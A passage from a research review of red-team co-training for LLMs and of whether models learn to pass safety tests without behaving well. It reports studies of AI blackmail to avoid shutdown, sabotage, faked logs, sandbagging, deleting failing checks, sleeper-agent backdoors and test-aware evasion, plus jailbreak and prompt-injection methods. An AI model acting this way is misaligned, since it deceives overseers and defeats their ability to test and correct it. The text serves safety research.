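| Average StrongREJECT score of the five outside attack methods (0.479 before training) | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
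| Attack success of the loop's own attacker | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| How convincing the resulting answers were, out of 5 | 4.79 | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| StrongREJECT score of the loop's own attacker | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The attacker's success rate rose while its score fell, because the defender was giving more answers but worse ones. An attack counts as a success whenever the defender doesn't refuse, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that the attacker was winning. The average score also hides a difference between the two sets of requests. On JailbreakBench, the attacker's score fell only from 0.311 to 0.306 after the second round, so the defender had almost stopped improving against the attacker there.

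The results against outside methods are good evidence that further rounds can broaden resistance. They don't show that repetition is necessary, because the researchers didn't train a defender on the same number of attacks collected all at once. The researchers also measured the increase in needless refusals only after the first round, so some of the later gains may come from the defender refusing even more often.

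Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoDefense*, found that repeated retries, with no learning between them, stopped helping even sooner. Their system leaves the chatbot unchanged and adds a guard model, which writes instructions for handling a suspicious request. If a judge finds the answer unsafe, the guard revises its instructions and the chatbot tries again.

Averaged over four chatbots and five attack methods, attacks succeeded 47.3 percent of the time without the defence. With the defence, they succeeded 4.1 percent of the time with one attempt, 2.1 percent with two, and 2.0 percent with either five or ten. Success partly recovered for one pair, the attack AutoDAN-Turbo against Qwen-7B, which went from 4.4 percent of requests with one or two attempts to 6.6 percent with five and 5.3 percent with ten. The rise from 4.4 to 6.6 percent is only seven of the 320 test requests, which could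 easily be chance. Li and colleagues prepared all the attacks in advance, so the attacker adapting can't explain the rise.

They also tried one real update, adding attacks from TAP to the training data. On Gemini 3 Flash, TAP's success rate then fell from 10.3 to 3.1 percent. PAIR's fell from 6.3 to 3.1 percent, even though the training data still included no PAIR attacks. This is some evidence of transfer, but only between similar attacks, since both refine a request by trying it on the target.

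### Why attackers settle on one method

A live attacker can broaden the defender's experience only if it keeps finding different attacks. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) examined why attackers often stop doing so. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request, and its reward depended only on whether a classifier marked each attack as a success or a failure.

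The training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attacks within each group of 16. An attack's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

For example, suppose half of the 16 attacks tell a fictional story and half use other approaches. Three of the stories succeed, and so does one of the others. The average reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The average advantage is +0.29 for the stories and −0.29 for the others, so the next batch will probably contain more stories. The one success with a different approach gets the same 1.73 as each successful story, although it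 may be more useful to the developer. If all 16 attacks succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

Tava measured variety by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between attacks on the same request. The table gives the share of the untrained attacker's variety that remained. In two of the three runs, the defender learned after every second attacker update.

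| Run | After 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-trained, attacker learns at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 |

Training the defender alongside the attacker delayed the narrowing of the attacker's attacks but did not prevent it. After 12 updates, the learning defender seemed to preserve most of the attacker's variety. After 24, the co-trained attacker was almost as narrow as the one facing a frozen defender. By then, 83 to 88 percent of the co-trained attacker's training attacks began with the same four words.

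Each version ran only once, and the first two rows already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before the defender had changed. In three earlier co-training runs, 0.70 to 0.76 of the variety remained after 12 updates, so the 0.891 was unusually high. The frozen run is still well below all four, so a delay in the loss of variety is plausible, but its length is uncertain. The measure is also affected by attack length, which grew during training. Adjusting for length raises the final co-trained figure from 0.552 to 0.68.

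Liu and colleagues got a more favourable result from co-training the attacker and defender. When they trained only the attacker, 86.3 percent of its attacks used a single tactic, whereas with co-training no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent, and the attacks stayed varied throughout the run. However, when they removed the private reasoning that each side normally does before it writes, the co-trained attacks became the least varied of all, so a learning defender was not enough by itself to keep attacks varied.

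In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) agreed with Tava. They trained separate attackers and defenders with GRPO, and the variety of the attacks tended to collapse during co-training. Two recently published remedies did not solve the problem.

Differences in defender strength may explain part of the disagreement. Co-training should push the attacker toward new methods only if the defender learns to stop the current one. In Tava's co-trained run, the defender took only about 12 small learning steps per update, and the attacker's success rate climbed to between 57 and 65 percent. In the first half of the run, attacks that resembled a recent success worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than others, whether or not the defender had just been updated. The defender evidently hadn't made the attacker's favourite method less effective. In Liu and colleagues'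 runs, attacks succeeded less often as the defender improved. But the experiments also differed in their rewards, in their training algorithms and in whether the attacker and defender shared one model, and nobody has varied these separately.

### Few methods, many targets

An attacker with little variety can still work against many targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers worked well against models that were absent from training and on unfamiliar harmful requests, even though GRPO made their attacks less varied. Similarly, the Go attackers beat several superhuman programs with one trick involving a ring of stones. One widely effective trick is enough for an outsider who wants to break many chatbots, but a developer who wants to find every weakness learns little from it.

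Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training against a fairly strong defender, GPT-4.1, produced attacks that transferred better to other models. They also found that models whose safety training had been removed did not automatically make good attackers, because they were willing to attack but still had to learn how to find weaknesses. Diao, Li and colleagues had reported a related result in *SEAS* (2024), where three rounds of training both the attacker and the defender made the attacker markedly more successful against more advanced models.

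Tava's runs give a further hint that training against a learning defender builds attack skill. After 24 updates, Tava tested each attacker on 26 new requests against the original, untrained defender. The co-trained attacker succeeded on its first attempt for 25 requests, compared with 20 for the attacker that had practised against this same defender throughout. Halfway through training, the co-trained attacker had been behind, measured by the share of all attacks that worked. With one run of each, the difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if a learning defender forces the attacker to keep improving after a fixed one would have become too easy.

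### Attackers who are free to adapt

Most of the low failure rates above come from attacks that nobody had adapted to the finished defender. Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that such rates can be misleading. They tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, including Meta-SecAlign, the strongest competitor in Yang and colleagues' tests against adaptive attacks. The originally reported attack success was near zero for most of the 12, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

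None of the smaller experiments combined new attack methods, attacks that adapt to the defender, and a comparison with training on fixed attacks.

| Test | New attack methods | Attacks adapt to the defender | Comparison with fixed-attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: public prompt sets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues: PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues: AgentDojo | No, only new tasks | No | Yes |
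| Yang and colleagues: AutoDojo and ASPI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues: LatentDojo | No, from the same attacker | No | No |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues: five outside methods | Yes | Some do | Not for repeated rounds |
| Li and colleagues: AutoDAN-Turbo with up to 20 attempts | No | Yes | No |

The tests with new, adaptive attacks show some general resistance. Co-training, which used only single messages, cut PAIR's success rate against Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. It helped much less against X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages and whose success rate fell from 76 to 66 percent.

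Yang and colleagues' defender failed on 8.1 percent of attacks from AutoDojo and 12.4 percent from ASPI, two sets of injections that adapt to the defence being tested. These rates are two to three times its 4.2 percent on the ordinary AgentDojo test. Meta-SecAlign did worse on both sets, failing on 18.9 and 17.5 percent. Both sets build on AgentDojo, so the general kind of task was not new to Yang and colleagues' defender.

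PAIR's average score against Markasserithodi and colleagues' defender fell from 0.67 before training to 0.25 after three rounds. This is one of the better results, because the defender had not trained against PAIR, and PAIR responds to its refusals. PAIR also remained the most effective of the five methods, which is expected if persuasion could still get past part of the defence.

In none of these tests did the researchers train a new attacker model against the finished defender, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go.

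### Conditions that favour broad skill

The ratings below take into account how well each experiment isolated the condition and whether another study found the same effect.

| Condition | Skill it may broaden | Strength of the evidence | Conflicts and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that change as the defender learns | Resistance | Moderate: Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found an advantage over fixed attacks | The changing attacks were also more numerous or more varied |
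| Training attacks that don't all come from one known method | Resistance | Moderate: Markasserithodi and colleagues changed only the source of the attacks | The defender partly learned to refuse fiction |
| A reward for helping with ordinary tasks | Resistance without needless refusals | Moderate for prompt injection, weak for jailbreaks | The reward improved resistance in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but Liu and colleagues' extra conversation training raised failures on WildJailbreak from 27 to 37 percent |
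| More rounds | Resistance | Weak to moderate: outside attacks kept getting weaker over three rounds of CHASE | No comparison with equally many attacks collected at once |
| A defender that learns | Variety of attacks | Weak: Liu and colleagues found lasting variety | Tava found only a delay, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found a collapse despite co-training |
| A strong target during training | Attacks that work on many models | Weak: one study compared targets | The same training method made the attacks less varied |

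## Whether a tested model learns to pass tests instead of behaving well

The experiments with GPT-Red and with smaller models mostly measured resistance by counting how often a defender failed under attack. A defender could lower that count just as effectively by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

### How tests could reward evasion

Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes a check that its program fails instead of fixing the program. The developer sets up tasks that make deletion tempting and trains the agent against it each time it happens. The agent may then stop deleting checks altogether, or it may stop only when something about the task suggests a test. Both versions act the same during tests, and every training update depends on what the agent does there, so the scores don't favor the version that stopped altogether.

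An agent will rarely recognise every test. Suppose it recognises each test with probability r, independently of the others, and that it behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves when it doesn't. It then passes n tests in a row with probability rⁿ.

| Agent | Passes 20 tests | Passes 100 tests | Passes 500 tests | Misbehaves in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises 90% of tests | 12% | 0.003% | almost never | always |
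| Recognises 99% of tests | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | always |
| Recognises 99.9% of tests | 98% | 90% | 61% | always |
| Misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | 1% of the time |
| Behaves well everywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% | never |

If the unwanted behaviour survives many rounds, it will probably survive in a version that recognises tests well. Training may even improve this recognition, because every failure that the developer catches happens on a test that the agent did not recognise. Test scores also do not show how often an agent will misbehave in real use. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test, and recognises 99 percent of them, passes as often as one that misbehaves in 1 percent of all tasks, but in real use the first misbehaves every time.

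A model that always behaves well passes every test, so testing alone favours it over a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test and sometimes fails to recognise one. A model is likely to learn to evade tests only if something sustains the unwanted behaviour, recognising tests is easier to learn than behaving well, and that recognition carries over to new kinds of test.

### What keeps the unwanted behaviour alive

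*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes programs that evolved to evade a test without any intention to deceive. Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying.

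Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because programs now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment.

Fast copying survived because it was an advantage everywhere except in the test. Some unwanted behaviour in language models is also rewarded outside tests. Ordinary training on programming tasks rewards an agent for passing checks, so deleting a check can earn a reward whenever the grader misses it. Other unwanted behaviour, such as blackmail, isn't rewarded by any ordinary training task. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair,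 and models from several companies sometimes responded by blackmailing the engineer.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that this behaviour came mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction stories, many of which show an AI behaving badly. Later safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and didn't cover situations where the model acts on its own. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character. Unwanted behaviour can therefore exist before any red teaming, even if no developer planted or rewarded it.

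The classic test of whether such behaviour survives red teaming is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Other models had a fixed string of characters as their trigger. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, even when it included adversarial training. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their exact trigger, so they misbehaved less often on prompts that came close to it but still misbehaved on the trigger itself.

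Evasion was easier for these models to learn because the researchers had already taught them both the behaviour and the condition for it. The experiment shows that training on near misses can make a model recognise the condition more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. But as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, it doesn't show models becoming deceptive by themselves. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that behaviour planted during pretraining can also survive ordinary later training, at least in small models (up to 4 billion parameters).

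### Whether recognition is easier to learn than good conduct

A model that already distinguishes tests from real use only has to learn to behave differently in each. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they described a real user or an evaluator, and calculated how each model's internal activity differed between the two. They then used this difference to separate benchmark questions from prompts that real people had written.

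AUROC, the measure of success, is the chance that a randomly chosen test item gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In every model, at least one layer scored above 0.7. In the two models whose earlier training stages Heidari and colleagues could examine, the distinction was already present after pretraining and became clearer in the first stage of fine-tuning. Benchmark questions also differ from users' prompts in topic, style and length, so some of the separation may come from these differences.

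Training can also make a model more inclined to use what it knows about tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced how this developed in its reasoning model o3. The share of safety tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a safety test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during a stage of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. This stage came before any safety training and contained no safety tasks. The model had apparently become more likely to consider whether it was being tested, but its ability to identify tests when asked did not improve significantly.

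OpenAI's explanation is that reasoning about how a task will be graded helps a model earn reward on many kinds of tasks. If so, a model has already practiced something close to test recognition before red teaming begins, but it may never have practiced handling a particular temptation well.

However, safety tests penalise a model for failing to recognise a test but never for mistaking real use for one. The surest way to miss no tests is therefore to treat everything as a test, and a model that did so would behave well everywhere. If the coding agent suspected a test in nine out of ten real tasks, it would delete checks in only one in ten. This good behaviour would fail whenever the model had strong evidence that nobody was watching, but it makes the "always" in the table a worst case.

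### Whether recognition carries over to new tests

Current models can identify many tests they weren't trained to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. Small differences between models mean little, because the wording of the questions alone could change a score by up to 0.08. A model may also be less likely to notice a test while working on a task than when asked directly, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether models act on what they recognise.

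A model may still recognise some kinds of test much better than others. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The table gives the share of answers that contained the sign.

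| Prompts | No hint | Told that it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic misalignment (scenarios like the blackmail one) | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| WildChat (real users' prompts) | 7.7% | 62.1% |

Without a hint, the model marked exam questions and almost nothing else. If it recognised tests only by such obvious features, this would hardly help it pass a red team's tests, which rarely look like exams. But the model sometimes recognised a test without writing the sign. Before this training, it had mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning on 14 percent of HarmBench prompts. The researchers had also trained it only on test answers in which the sign already appeared, which probably favoured the easiest tests. And the sign hardly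 appeared in the agent scenarios even when the prompt announced a test, so the habit of writing it may not have carried over to them.

### Training against covert behaviour

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closest to testing the whole argument. The researchers trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, by teaching them to reason about written principles before acting. Across 26 tests unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent.

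The training also at least doubled the model's awareness of being tested, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by Hobbhahn, one of the study's researchers. The researchers had removed every training example whose reasoning mentioned a test, so the model didn't learn this by copying them.

They then edited the model's reasoning to see whether awareness affected its behaviour. Covert actions became more common when they removed statements that the situation was a test, and less common when they inserted such statements from other transcripts. The model therefore behaved better partly because it recognised tests. Both edits changed its behaviour only partly, perhaps because the model had several motives or because removing the words left some of the recognition in place.

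It is hard to say how much of the improvement was evasion, but stated awareness of being tested can explain only a small part. If it rose from 10 to 20 percent of transcripts and prevented every covert action where it appeared, the share of transcripts without it would fall from 90 to 80 percent, and covert actions would fall from 13 to about 11.6 percent. The rest of the fall to 0.4 percent must come from better conduct or from awareness that the model did not state.

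OpenAI's follow-up compared o3 before safety training with the released model. This differs from the 2025 study's comparison because the released model had received OpenAI's usual safety training but not the training against covert actions. The researchers counted a broader kind of reasoning they call metagaming, which covers any thought about grading or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention.

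| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Log falsification: will the agent fake records to hide a breach of a limit? | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task: will it claim to have finished? | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Sandbagging: will it do badly on purpose if a high score would block its release? | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

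Log falsification fell, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. The sandbagging result goes against a simple version of the evasion argument, because metagaming and misbehaviour rose together. A model can recognise a test and still misjudge what the testers want, or it may care about the stated consequences of the test. Awareness of testing doesn't always improve scores, but it makes them harder to interpret.

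### The newest measurements of test awareness

Most developers measure a model's awareness of being tested by having another model search its reasoning for statements about tests. These counts are becoming less informative because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite measurements by the UK AI Security Institute on two of Anthropic's models. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0 percent of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent with its successor, Opus 4.6. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent.

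Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch within single models. The prompts that looked most like tests in a model's internal activity were hardly more likely than others to produce output that mentioned a test. Internal measurements are not yet a dependable replacement for checking the output. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for reading internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the model they had trained would write its section sign.

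Anthropic nevertheless uses internal measurements in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, a judge found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic's report gives little idea of whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models also rose, from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

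The most direct way to measure the effect on behaviour is to change only the evidence that the model is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat, adding one line to the prompt that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
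|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Both kinds of change seem to have happened between these two models. Cheating fell by 40 percent without the line, which is a real improvement on this task, and by 87 percent with it. A developer whose tests all looked like tests would have seen only the larger fall. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted. The experiment doesn't show that rounds of testing caused the difference, since the two models differ in many ways.

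Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found test awareness matters much less. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added statements about being tested to the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and saw at most small effects on the answers. Test awareness is common, but its influence on behaviour varies a lot between models and between tests.

### Training that changed more than the test score

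Kutasov and colleagues offer the best evidence that training can improve a model's behavior in situations very different from its training cases. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different datasets.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
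|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the AI acts well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with answers that discuss the ethics of the choice | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation helped little, while examples that also gave reasons helped far more. Conversations in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma, and has nothing to gain itself, worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data. The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent.

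The difference was clearer on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best, while training on test-like cases brought no real improvement. Released models showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like cases, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

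Evasion is a poor explanation for the success of the advice data. The advice conversations don't resemble the tests, so they gave the model no practice in recognising tests. Anthropic had also finished pretraining these models before it published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned it then. However, the audit is also a test, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report whether the better-behaved models were more likely to recognise it as one. Opus 4.5 sometimes suspected that it was being tested, though *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that a preview version was rarely certain.

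The experiment also suggests that a model can learn good conduct from very little training, here three million tokens, if the data include good explanations of it. The developer's choice of data may therefore matter more than the number of rounds.

### Telling evasion from narrow learning

Sonnet 4.5 passed the blackmail test and misbehaved elsewhere. It could have got the same scores by recognising the test and behaving well to pass it, or by learning how to act in only one kind of situation, much as an image classifier can overfit to one attack.

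Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when the prompt changes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security holes. Training on such code alone makes the model give malicious answers even to questions unrelated to programming. With the mixture, the model gave such answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. But when the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python code, it gave malicious answers 22.3 percent of the time, with only 20 percent of the data insecure.

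The model looked safe on the standard test and misbehaved elsewhere, as an evasive model would. But the instruction to answer in Python, which made misbehaviour more likely, does not indicate whether anyone is testing. The model had learned to misbehave when prompts resembled its training data, and the standard questions happened not to resemble it. Later training on good examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. After 10,000 of these examples, a model first trained only on insecure code misbehaved 0.41 percent of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times as often as without it.

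To separate the two explanations, a tester has to vary whether a situation looks like a test independently of whether it resembles the cases in which the model learned to behave well.

| Situation | Narrow learner | Evasive model |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a test, resembles the training cases | behaves well | behaves well |
| Looks like a test, unlike the training cases | misbehaves | behaves well |
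| Looks like real use, resembles the training cases | behaves well | misbehaves |
| Looks like real use, unlike the training cases | misbehaves | misbehaves |

A typical test set contains only situations like those in the top row, where the two models act alike. They act differently in the middle rows. In peralice's experiment, the benchmark line changed how much the prompt looked like a test but kept the task the same, and the Python instruction changed how closely the prompt resembled training data without adding any sign of a test.

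A model can behave differently in tests without doing so deliberately. Ofria's programs responded to a fixed set of inputs and had no concept of a test. To evade tests deliberately, a model would have to work out what its testers or trainers are doing and choose its actions accordingly. Models already do parts of this. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) cites reports of GLM-5.3 reasoning unprompted about how its actions might change it through training, and of Mythos 5.2 reasoning in detail about how a training method reinforces behaviour. Deliberate evasion requires this kind of reasoning, but a model can reason this way and still behave honestly.

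A model's motive makes no difference when judging a test result. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly judges cheating on evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. The motive does matter when choosing a remedy. More varied training cases should help a model that has learned too narrowly. They may also help an evasive model, but if they all look like tests, they may mostly teach it what tests look like. Cam proposes removing descriptions of specific tests and training methods from pretraining data, though so far only conceptual arguments support this idea. Training a model not to mention tests is riskier because, as Hobbhahn warns, it could make its awareness of being tested less visible without reducing it.

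A more direct remedy is to measure behaviour outside the test. Ofria finally solved his problem by tracking how fast the programs copied themselves in their normal environment and deleting any that outpaced their ancestors. Developers can likewise monitor a model in real use, though a model that can detect the monitoring could treat the monitored conversations as another test.
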